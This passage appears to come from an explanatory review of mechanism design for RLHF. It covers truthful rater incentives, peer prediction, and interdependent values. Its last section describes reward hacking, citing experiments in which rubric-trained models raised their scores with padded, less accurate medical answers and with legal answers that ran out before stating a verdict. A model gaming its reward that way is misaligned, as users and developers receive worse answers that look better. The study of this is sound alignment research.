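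The researchers put every reward model on a common scale, for example with a highest reward of 1, so a group cannot multiply all its rewards, but it can still misreport their relative sizes. They prove that without payments, a group whose rewards are all positive but not all equal can always gain by understating its reward for its least favourite response. A VCG payment that also accounts for the training penalty makes it optimal for a group to report both its size and its rewards truthfully, and leaves no truthful group with a net loss. Under common training penalties, any other payment rule that ensures truthfulness differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report. If the reward models the provider uses are off by at most $\epsilon$ per response, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its rewards.

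Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute because the provider has to know how the model would have turned out without each group. With ten groups, this means ten more training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two methods that need less compute. The provider can compare the final model with checkpoints saved during training, which no longer strictly guarantees truthfulness, or stop each extra run early, which preserves truthfulness but may require the provider to pay a group. The VCG approach also doesn't extend to the max-min rule, because that objective isn't a sum over groups.

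The researchers tested the payments on the open language model Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. To save computing, the researchers trained one model for each reward and blended the two in different proportions, and the mechanism chose among the blends. The first group lied by either exaggerating its size or shifting its reported rewards away from those of the other group. Without the payments, both lies got it a model it liked better. With them, lying cost the group more than it gained, and truthful reporting was best in every setting shown. The theorem already implies the result with payments, so the experiment is more informative about the case without them, where crude lies were enough to change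 a real model's behaviour.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, design a similar charge for raters who report probabilities instead of choices. Suppose three raters put the chance that an answer is the better of two at 70%, 50% and 30%. The developer uses the average, 50%, and each rater's dissatisfaction is the squared gap between their own figure and the average. The first rater's dissatisfaction is 0.04. By reporting 100%, they could raise the average to 60% and cut their dissatisfaction to 0.01. A VCG charge for the harm to the other two raters would be 0.02 for the honest report and 0.08 for the exaggerated one. Exaggerating would therefore raise the sum of the first rater's dissatisfaction and charge from 0.06 to 0.09.

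Most RLHF projects don't charge raters. Park and colleagues suggest that public agencies could impose the charge through taxes, or companies could adjust what they pay each person. Such charges are easier to imagine for departments buying a model together than for crowdworkers, who would have to accept lower pay whenever their opinions changed the outcome.

### Careless raters

Paid raters with no stake in the model may still be careless, but the developer can use payments to reward care even with no correct answers to check their ratings against.

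One approach is peer prediction, which *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) defines as rewarding people only for how their reports compare with those of others. Paying for agreement alone would encourage everyone to choose the first answer every time. The Correlated Agreement mechanism prevents this by taking how often two people's reports match on the same question and subtracting how often they match on different questions. Two raters who always choose the first answer match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Two careful raters who match 73% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions earn an average of 0.23. The paper proves that when there are two possible reports, people who learn from their past rewards in ways that meet certain conditions end up reporting truthfully under this mechanism.

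The mechanism assumes that when one person honestly gives a report, another person is more likely to give the same one. Differences in taste can break this assumption. If raters form two equal camps that always disagree, a careful rater matches a random peer half the time, as does a rater who flips a coin, and both earn nothing on average. In the running example, 70% of raters choose P over Q, so a member of group B would agree with others more often by choosing P.

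In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a scheme for pairwise comparisons. In their model, raters choose how much effort to make and whether to be honest. They define three incentive properties that a good scheme should have. When they published the proposal, they hoped to prove that their scheme has these properties but had not yet done so.

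Developers can also audit raters' work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people who are supposed to check an AI system's output. It combines a bonus with audits of some of their work. In its basic simulation, effort equals the audit rate times the bonus. Effort remained above zero even when simulated workers responded only 25–75% as strongly to the bonus as the designer expected.

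Ordinary users are harder to audit or pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead uses a known performance gap between models to filter and weight feedback from unvetted users. This method relies on careful users usually noticing the gap, so it could also give less weight to users who want something different.

### Do real raters misreport?

The results on strategic raters come from theorems, simulations and calculations that treat recorded choices as honest. They show that raters can gain by lying but do not measure how often they lie. Rawat says developers should plan for the possibility of strategic and ideologically motivated raters, as well as inattentive ones.

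There is better evidence that labels are unreliable. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found substantial noise in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and removing the labels they identified as wrong improved the resulting models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency skewed ratings in particular directions, so averaging over more raters would not remove it. But neither finding is evidence of strategic misreporting, since fatigue, vague instructions or weak opinions could produce the same labels.

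Typical contractors would also find it hard to manipulate a model, because they don't choose which pairs they see, may not know how the developer combines the labels, and usually can't see what others have chosen. Strategic reporting is more plausible where participants care about the outcome and can coordinate, such as when departments negotiate over a shared model or an organised group rates a public chatbot.

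A developer would struggle to detect it in either case. Group A's false labels are identical to those of honest raters who rank the answers P, Q, R. Asking a question twice would not help, since a rater following a plan can give the same false answer both times.

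## Can a mechanism separate what raters know from what they want?

VCG payments make honesty the best strategy only if each person knows what every outcome is worth to them. Raters often don't, because the value of an answer depends partly on facts that someone else may know better. Suppose one rater in the running example discovers an error in Q that lowers its accuracy from 5 to 2. Q is then worth 2.1 less to each member of group A and 0.9 less to each member of group B, including those who haven't noticed the error. Economists call values interdependent when one person's information affects what an outcome is worth to others.

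A vote for P over Q can therefore reflect taste, such as caring more about accuracy than brevity, or evidence, such as knowing that Q is wrong. A developer would want to count a taste as one person's preference, but use evidence of an error to revise the estimate of what Q is worth to everyone.

### The same value for different reasons

Eric Maskin observed in 1992 that when buyers have both kinds of information, no auction can reliably give an item to whoever values it most. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) extends the result to choices among any set of outcomes and includes a two-person version of Maskin's example.

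One of the two will receive an item. Each privately knows their own taste for it, $t$, and has some evidence, $e$, about a quality that both care about. If the evidence has a weight of 1, the item is worth

$$v_i = t_i + e_1 + e_2$$

to person $i$. Suppose person 2 has a taste of 3 and evidence of 2, and person 1 is in one of two situations:

| Person 1's taste and evidence | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 | Who should get the item |
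|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | Person 2 |
| (5, 1) | 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | Person 1 |

The item is worth 8 to person 1 in both situations, so any given report brings person 1 the same benefit in both. Person 1 therefore has no reason to report differently, even though the right choice has flipped. Payments based on reports don't help. If the mechanism paid person 1 the item's reported value to person 2 whenever person 2 received it, reporting (2, 4) would earn 9. Someone whose true numbers were (5, 1) would also report (2, 4), since a payment of 9 is better than an item worth 8.

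Person 1's taste and evidence add up to 6 in both situations, and this sum fully describes person 1's behaviour. But as Bikhchandani points out, other people care only about the evidence, so no single number contains everything that matters to everyone.

*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) shows that, in a broad class of such auctions, no mechanism can do better than one that uses only the sums. Suppose the two situations are equally likely and person 2's numbers are always (3, 2). Always giving the item to person 1 is worth 8 on average, and always giving it to person 2 is worth 7.5. Person 1 should therefore always get it, although a mechanism that could see the evidence would achieve 8.5. The sums usually can't be used this way when a person cares about more than two outcomes, because each pair of outcomes may require a different sum.

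### The argument from equal cross-derivatives

The general proof looks at how well a person does when they report in their own best interest. Let $s_k$ be what the person knows about outcome $k$, $a_k$ the value to them of one more unit of $s_k$ if $k$ happens, and $q_k(s)$ the probability that the mechanism chooses $k$. Let $V(s)$ be their expected payoff, including payments. If $s_k$ rises slightly, the payoff changes at the rate

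$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_k} = a_k\, q_k(s).$$

The person might also adjust their report, but the report was already optimal, so a tiny adjustment makes no difference to this rate.

Differentiating $V$ by $s_k$ and then by the signal about another outcome, $s_m$, must give the same result as doing so in the reverse order. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained is the same whichever path the climber takes. It follows that

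$$a_k\,\frac{\partial q_k}{\partial s_m} = a_m\,\frac{\partial q_m}{\partial s_k}.$$

Payments don't appear in this equation, so every mechanism in which people report truthfully has to satisfy it, whatever it pays.

Evidence that matters to others but not to the person who has it doesn't affect $V$. By the same reasoning, it can't affect the probability of any outcome whose value to that person depends on their other information. Maskin's example has this form if we replace person 1's taste with the sum of taste and evidence. When the sum is fixed, the evidence no longer matters to person 1, so it can't affect the mechanism's choice. The simpler argument leaves open the possibility that two reports are equally good for person 1, who might then happen to make the one that leads to the right choice. Dasgupta and Maskin rule this out by assumption, but Jehiel and Moldovanu use the calculus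 to prove that such ties can matter only for exceptional values of the sum.

Their main theorem covers a case that looks easier. Each person has one signal per outcome, every signal matters to its owner, and the mechanism can attach a separate payment to each outcome. There are as many payments as signals, yet truthful reporting and the best choice are still compatible only if

$$\frac{a_k}{a_m} = \frac{A_k}{A_m},$$

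where $A_k$ is the effect of one more unit of $s_k$ on the total value to everyone.

For example, suppose only one person knows the qualities of two options, X and Y. A unit of quality in either is worth 1 to that person, but a unit in X is worth 3 to everyone together and a unit in Y is worth 2. The totals tie at 6 if the qualities are 2 and 3, and at 12 if they are 4 and 6. At each tie the informed person must also be indifferent, because a slight change in quality either way changes which option has the higher total, and they must be willing to report it. They like Y better by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so X must come with an extra payment of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. No single payment works in both cases, and the payment can depend only on which option the mechanism chooses. If it also depended on the report, the person would make whichever report brought more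 money for the same option.

The condition holds when information matters only to its owner, which is the setting where VCG works, or when each piece of information matters equally to everybody. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence. The impossibility remains even if people's evidence matters very little to others, but the loss can then be small. If evidence runs from 0 to 10 and each unit is worth 0.01 to the other person, a mechanism that ignores the evidence's value to that person loses at most 0.1.

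### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem concerns mechanisms that always choose the outcome with the highest total value. It allows payments of any size and doesn't require them to balance, so a developer who can't pay or charge people has even fewer options. It also assumes that different people's signals are statistically independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption.

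Raters' evidence is unlikely to be independent, since two people who check the same figure will usually find the same error. A mechanism can then use one person's report to test another's. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that this correlation makes some positive results possible, but note that the known methods may need payments that grow without limit as it weakens. These methods also depend on what people believe about one another's information. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) removes that dependence by requiring each person's strategy to be optimal whatever the others know. When values are interdependent and each person has several signals, the only deterministic rules that generally meet this standard are those that choose the same outcome regardless of what people report.

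Large groups offer another solution. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, report that small changes to VCG payments restore truthfulness when each person's information adds little to what the others jointly know. Applying this to raters would require several qualified people to judge the same pair, whereas OpenAI had a single contractor label most of the InstructGPT comparisons.

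The impossibility also disappears when each person's private signal is a single number, because there are then no cross-derivatives to match. In this case, Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that truthful reporting is compatible with choosing the best outcome if a monotonicity condition holds. Whenever a higher signal raises one outcome's value relative to another's for the person who holds it, it must also do so for the group as a whole.

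Dasgupta and Maskin show what can happen when this fails. Two oil prospectors want to drill the same land, and oil sells for 4 per unit. The first has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit extracted. The second has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. If the land holds $s$ units, which only the first prospector knows, drilling is worth $2s - 1$ to the first and $3s - 2$ to the second, so the second should drill whenever $s$ exceeds 1. With 1.2 units, the first prospector would make 1.4 by drilling, so they would demand at least that much extra to reveal the amount and step aside. With 0.8 units, they would make only 0.6 by drilling, so they would claim to have found 1.2 and take the payment.

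Evidence about whether an answer is correct probably satisfies the monotonicity condition in most cases, because nearly everyone values an answer more after learning that it is right. A developer who already knew raters' tastes might therefore be able to obtain their evidence about a single fact, but this becomes difficult when both the tastes and the evidence are unknown.

### Payments based on later data

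Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, study people who each have a private taste and a private signal about a fact that affects everyone. They want a mechanism that chooses the best outcome and in which nobody regrets being honest after learning what the others reported. They prove that mechanisms based only on reports can't always do both, even when each taste and each signal is a single number.

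Their solution is to choose the outcome from the reports, but to wait for data about the fact before settling the payments. Person $i$ receives

$$h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(x, \hat\omega, \theta_j).$$

Here $x$ is the chosen outcome, $\hat\omega$ is the later estimate of the fact, $\theta_j$ is person $j$'s reported taste and $u_j$ is the resulting value to person $j$. The term $h_i$ can be anything that person $i$'s report doesn't affect. As with VCG, the rest of the payment plus person $i$'s own value equals the total value to everyone, so person $i$ does best by reporting both taste and evidence truthfully.

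In the two-person example, suppose the item's common quality, $e_1 + e_2$, can be observed after someone receives it. The mechanism can then charge person 1 whatever the item is worth to person 2. With (2, 4), the quality is 6 and the price is 9, so person 1, who values the item at 8, is better off without it. With (5, 1), the quality is 3 and the price is 6, so person 1 gains 2 by getting the item. Person 1 now does best by being honest in both situations, because the price depends on the actual quality and not on what person 1 says about it.

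Another of their examples separates the reward for knowledge from the charge for taste. Two people choose a number together. Each wants it to equal an unknown true value plus a personal bias, and loses the square of the distance from that target. Under one version of the payments, an honest person expects to receive

$$(\text{shift in the best estimate due to their evidence})^2 - \tfrac14(\text{difference between the two biases})^2.$$

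Someone whose evidence moves the estimate by 3 and whose bias differs from the other person's by 4 receives 9 − 4 = 5. If the biases differ by 8, the result is 9 − 16 = −7, so that person pays 7.

Honesty is optimal if the later estimate reveals the fact exactly. It is also optimal if the estimate is noisy but right on average, provided that everyone's value changes linearly with the fact. Group C's limit violates that condition. Suppose an answer's true accuracy is 6.5 and a fact check reports 5.5 or 7.5 with equal probability. The check is right on average, but half the time it would imply that group C rejects an answer they actually accept.

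If the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks to zero, at essentially the same rate as the estimate's error. This result requires values to change smoothly with the fact, so it doesn't cover a sharp limit like group C's either. Participants must also know how the estimate behaves, and the designer can't simply compute the estimate from their original reports, because they could manipulate it through those reports. The proofs fail if one person's taste directly affects another's value, as when a rater wants other users to get what those users like.

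When outside data aren't available, a second round of reports can sometimes replace them. In *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2004) has people experience the outcome and report how much they benefited before payments are settled. Bergemann and colleagues need second reports only about the common fact, and base each person's payment on what the others say. People then gain nothing in the second round by either lying or being honest.

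### Advertisements and language models

Online advertising already uses payments of this kind, since what an advertiser pays depends on how often users click. Bergemann and colleagues show that charging the winner the second-highest value per click works if every advertisement would attract clicks at the same rate. It can fail if the rates differ. Suppose one advertiser values a click at 3 and gets clicks 10% of the time, while another values a click at 2 and gets them 20% of the time. The second should win, because showing its advertisement is worth 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. But the first can win by claiming a click rate of 100%. It then pays 2 per click and makes a profit of 0.1 per showing. To set the right price, the platform would need to know how often users would have clicked the losing advertisement, which they never saw.

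Bergemann and colleagues also apply their method to text that a language model writes on behalf of several parties, such as advertisers. Novikov describes an earlier proposal, the token auction, in which each party submits a bid and its own model's probabilities for the next piece of text. Bergemann and colleagues note that this approach assumes the parties' models are truthful. In their own method, each party reports its preferences and its private data about the context, such as what the user wants or which answer is correct. The platform then maximises the parties' total expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. If the penalty is a KL divergence, the solution has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with the sum of the parties' expected rewards in place of the fitted score.

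The platform then estimates the context from users' reactions, such as clicks, follow-up questions and time spent reading, and uses the estimate to set the payments. Parties can earn money for information that improves the text and pay for pulling it towards their own interests. Bergemann and colleagues state that their earlier guarantees carry over but omit the proof. They also assume, without testing it, that users' reactions give a good enough estimate.

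### From bidders to raters

None of these papers studies raters, so applying their results to RLHF is an inference. The results don't apply to a paid rater with no stake in the model, because that rater has no motive to misrepresent what they know. The rater's label still mixes taste with evidence, but only because the form has a single question. A developer can ask separately which answer the rater prefers and whether either answer contains an error.

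Asking separate questions is not enough when raters care how the model will behave. Someone who dislikes long answers could report an error in P that doesn't exist. The developer would then need later data to check such claims. The most natural source is fact checks, such as running code, comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or opening a cited page.

In a simple scheme, the developer would ask a rater for the probability that an answer is correct, then check the answer and pay 1 minus the squared error. A rater who believes the probability is 80% expects 0.84 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%. The payment therefore discourages this exaggeration only if the rater gains less than 0.04 from how it changes the model. The payments of Bergemann and colleagues avoid that problem by making each person bear their effect on everyone else, but those effects must be measured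 in money. Checking every answer would be expensive, but the developer could check a random tenth and multiply the payment by ten. The average payment would be the same, but each rater would face more risk.

The checks have to be accurate. In the annotation study described earlier, fewer than half of qualified crowdworkers' error marks were correct, so a second opinion from similar people could be wrong in a consistent direction.

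User outcomes can also serve as later data when they are closely tied to the fact in question, such as whether a repair worked. Users' approval is a weaker signal. Voters in Search Arena favoured answers with irrelevant citations about as much as answers with supporting ones, and collecting more such votes wouldn't make them a better measure of correctness. Outcomes also exist only for the answer a user received, so the other answer has none, as with the losing advertisement. A fact check can cover both answers in a pair, but to compare outcomes a developer would have to randomly give different answers to different users.

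For some questions, no useful data arrive in time. Nobody can check a 30-year forecast before the next training run, and one patient's recovery doesn't show whether the medical advice was right. The developer would then have to rely on overlapping raters or second reports, or accept that some of the evidence stays hidden. People may also disagree about whether a moral judgment such as "this advice is cruel" is a taste or a fact that should matter to everyone, and the developer would have to decide that before designing any payments.

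## What happens when a policy is optimised against the single score?

A reward model can leave out an attribute that people care about and still rank existing responses well. Suppose users value accuracy and brevity equally, but the score counts only accuracy. The reference policy gives an answer with accuracy 7 and brevity 5 60% of the time, one with accuracy 4 and brevity 5 39% of the time, and a very long one with accuracy 8 and brevity 0 1% of the time. When two answers from this policy differ, they nearly always differ only in accuracy, so the score ranks the better one first 96% of the time.

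Training changes which answers are common. The table shows the results of the formula for the optimal policy at several values of $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. True value is the average of accuracy and brevity.

| $\beta$ | (7, 5) | (4, 5) | (8, 0) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 93% | 3% | 4% | 7.0 | 5.9 |
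| 0.2 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Mild training helps because it replaces the inaccurate answer with a better one. Stronger training keeps raising the score, but the policy now usually gives the long answer, which leaves users worse off than before training. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example and shows that true quality falls below its starting level once $\beta$ is small enough.

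Mistakes in scoring the highest-scoring responses cause most of the loss in the policy's quality. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that optimising against a score that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly gives close to the best possible results at moderate KL divergence.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

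In their model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, $t_1$, and higher-order thinking, $t_2$. This costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$ and is worth $B(t_1,t_2)$ to the school. The school has a noisy measure of $t_1$ and none of $t_2$, and pays a fixed sum plus $\alpha$ per unit of measured performance. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\big(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\big)}.$$

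Subscripts on $B$ and $C$ are partial derivatives, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the teacher takes away from higher-order thinking for each unit added to basic skills. Suppose an extra unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 and the teacher doesn't mind risk. If the ratio is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the tasks support each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. Rewarding the measured task harms the unmeasured one only when they compete for effort.

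Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor who divides effort between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and attention to detail, which the customer can't. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, that the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to put no effort into detail. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide the work as the customer asks.

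The comparison with training is an analogy, since a language model has no wage and no dislike of work. A small $\beta$ corresponds to a strong incentive, and the reference policy to what the contractor does without a bonus. Both involve competition for something limited, such as the space in an answer in training.

Suppose a policy divides 10 units of effort between a scored and an unscored attribute, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives the highest true value, $2\sqrt5 \approx 4.47$. Maximising the score alone puts all 10 units into the scored attribute and gives $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, a loss of 29%. True value may still rise at first. If the policy starts with 1 unit on the scored attribute and 9 on the other, true value rises from 4 to 4.47 as effort shifts, then falls to 3.16.

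### Proxies that omit attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about this kind of decline. In its model, true value depends on $L$ attributes and increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be at once, and each attribute has a minimum. An AI system optimises a proxy for true value that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

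Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a scored one. The outcome need not be disastrous. In the square-root example, the minimum is zero effort, and the policy still delivers 3.16.

The second theorem gives conditions under which true value eventually falls below any level $u$ one cares to name:

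- For every $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than $u$.
- The minimum of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Compactness fails if value is $s_1 + s_2$ and the resource constraint is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$, because moving resources from one attribute to the other leaves total value unchanged. It typically holds when returns diminish, so that each further gain in a scored attribute is worth less than what is given up for it. Whether the second condition holds depends on the attribute, since the length of an answer is limited but a medical answer can be wrong enough to kill someone.

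Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

The theorem describes unlimited optimisation of a proxy that omits some attributes. RLHF usually involves much less optimisation. A reward model also takes the whole response as input, so it is more likely to give an attribute too little weight than none.

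### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue more broadly that any optimised AI agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. They argue that this follows from five axioms, which they consider undeniable.

| Axiom | Content | Role in the main result |
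|---|---|---|
| Multi-dimensional quality | Quality has $N \ge 2$ attributes | Necessary, since effort must have somewhere else to go |
| Finite evaluation | The evaluation produces $K < N$ numbers | Not sufficient to cause distortion |
| Effective optimisation | The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation | Necessary |
| Resource finiteness | Total effort is limited | Necessary, since otherwise attributes don't compete |
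| Combinatorial interaction | Pairs of tools create new attributes | None; it supports a separate result |

The proof also needs a formula for what the agent maximises. Let $w_i$ be the true weight of attribute $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. Wang and Huang assume that the agent acts as if the weights were

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers attribute } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

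Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives behaviour. An uncovered attribute loses weight relative to every covered one, so with a fixed budget and diminishing returns it gets less effort than it should. In the square-root example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and all other weights equal to 1, the agent puts 8 units into the covered attribute and 2 into the uncovered one, for a true value of 4.24. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the true value falls towards 3.16.

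The distortion comes from the formula, which gives uncovered attributes no weight in the reward, and not from the finite-evaluation axiom. The axiom allows any kind of evaluation, but the formula describes only evaluations that report some attributes and ignore the others. For example, a score of $\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two amounts of effort, satisfies the axiom because it is one number for two attributes. Maximising it still gives the even split and the full 4.47.

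Wang and Huang's theorem shows that an incomplete score distorts effort, but not that a single score must be incomplete. They reject the idea that one overall score could cover everything, arguing that a single number lets the agent improve in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. But if the score equals true value, that direction is the one in which true value rises fastest, and small moves at right angles to it barely change true value.

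The formula also assumes that effort on one attribute does not improve the others. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks when attributes improve together, as when checking sources makes an answer both more accurate and more complete.

They propose the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ as an index for predicting distortion before deployment, and state that a covered attribute gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. The second claim is wrong as stated, because effort depends on how an attribute's ratio compares with the ratios of other attributes. If the scored attribute's reward weight in the square-root example is 0.9 instead of 1, it still gets 7.8 units, well above the ideal 5.

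The fifth axiom concerns agents that use tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools add at least 55 attributes and 100 tools add at least 5,050. A developer who evaluates five attributes per tool would then cover at most 50 of the 55 and at most 500 of the 5,050. This count leaves out that a score for the final result could reflect many interactions without measuring each one.

### Experiments in which the score rose and quality fell

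Much of the recent evidence comes from rubric-based training, in which a language model checks a response against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted sum of the results. This reward is a single score, but it does not come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to human comparisons.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Three stronger language models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

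The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of them, criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish the cause.

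*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. Its researchers also trained a small model on medical rubrics. The model's score for rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

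Before training, the researchers had edited the model's answers to see which changes the reward favoured. Naming an extra item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then kept the criteria word for word but gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. After training with this reward, the physician score was 34.9. Having the judge give one overall verdict on the full list brought it to 36.7. Reweighting the original sum left it at 25.3, and making answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1. All these rewards were single numbers, so part of the loss comes from how the criteria were combined. But none brought the physician score back to its level before training. In creative and other writing tasks, quality improved under the ordinary sum, and the researchers don't know why.

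In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written score that counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored correctness. The score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the required answer came last, so a long response could be cut off before reaching it. As responses grew to fill the limit, the share that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, though the later figure rests on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid giving an answer or ran out of tokens.

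Two other experiments suggest that the weight on the neglected attribute matters. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that scores on conciseness criteria declined steadily during rubric training. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a model rewarded for both coverage and precision gave answers that were 2.64 points more concise and 0.76 points more factually correct, on seven-point scales, than those of a model rewarded for coverage alone.

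### Omitted attributes and badly learned scores

A score can also fail because the reward model learned the wrong thing from its data. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, blame noisy labels and shortcuts, such as a preference for long answers or a certain style. Their method builds the reward from a few active factors to discourage these shortcuts. It still produces one score and uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

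One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether unlimited data of the same kind would remove the error. If long answers won in the training data only because they happened to be more accurate, adding comparisons that vary length and accuracy separately would correct the score. But more of the same labels won't help if raters never notice a wrong figure or the developer never asks about it.

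Some well-known evidence of over-optimisation concerns learning errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues that compare the score a policy optimises with the score from a separate reference reward model. The gap between the two scores shows how far the policy exploits the first model's quirks, but it can't reveal an attribute that both models leave out.

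Mahmoud and colleagues separate the effects of judge error from those of gaps in the rubrics by changing the judge. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. The strong judge therefore removed more than half of the decline, and the researchers attribute the rest largely to what the rubrics leave out.

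### Staying close and asking again

Developers can limit the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point and by collecting feedback on its new responses. In the first table of this section, $\beta = 1$ gives a better result than either no training or strong training. A small move can also do little harm. In the square-root example, shifting one unit away from an even split lowers the total value by only 0.02. But if the unscored attribute has only 2 units, losing one more lowers the total value by 0.24.

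Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give theoretical support for both measures. If the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true value rises. If it can't, the designer can score the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value, let the system make a small change, and then choose again. Each step increases true value as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough. Combining the two measures leads to the best possible state. However, the designer has to know how much each attribute is worth at every step, which anonymous comparisons often don't reveal.

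Experiments give mixed evidence on whether limiting optimisation helps. In the weak-judge medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, performance on an independent health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Stopping early would have helped, but the training reward kept rising and could not have been used to decide when to stop. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty on distance from the starting policy restored the physician score only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning. When the training was repeated without a penalty, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a reason why limiting distance is an imperfect safeguard: a score can already be badly wrong about the starting policy's own responses.

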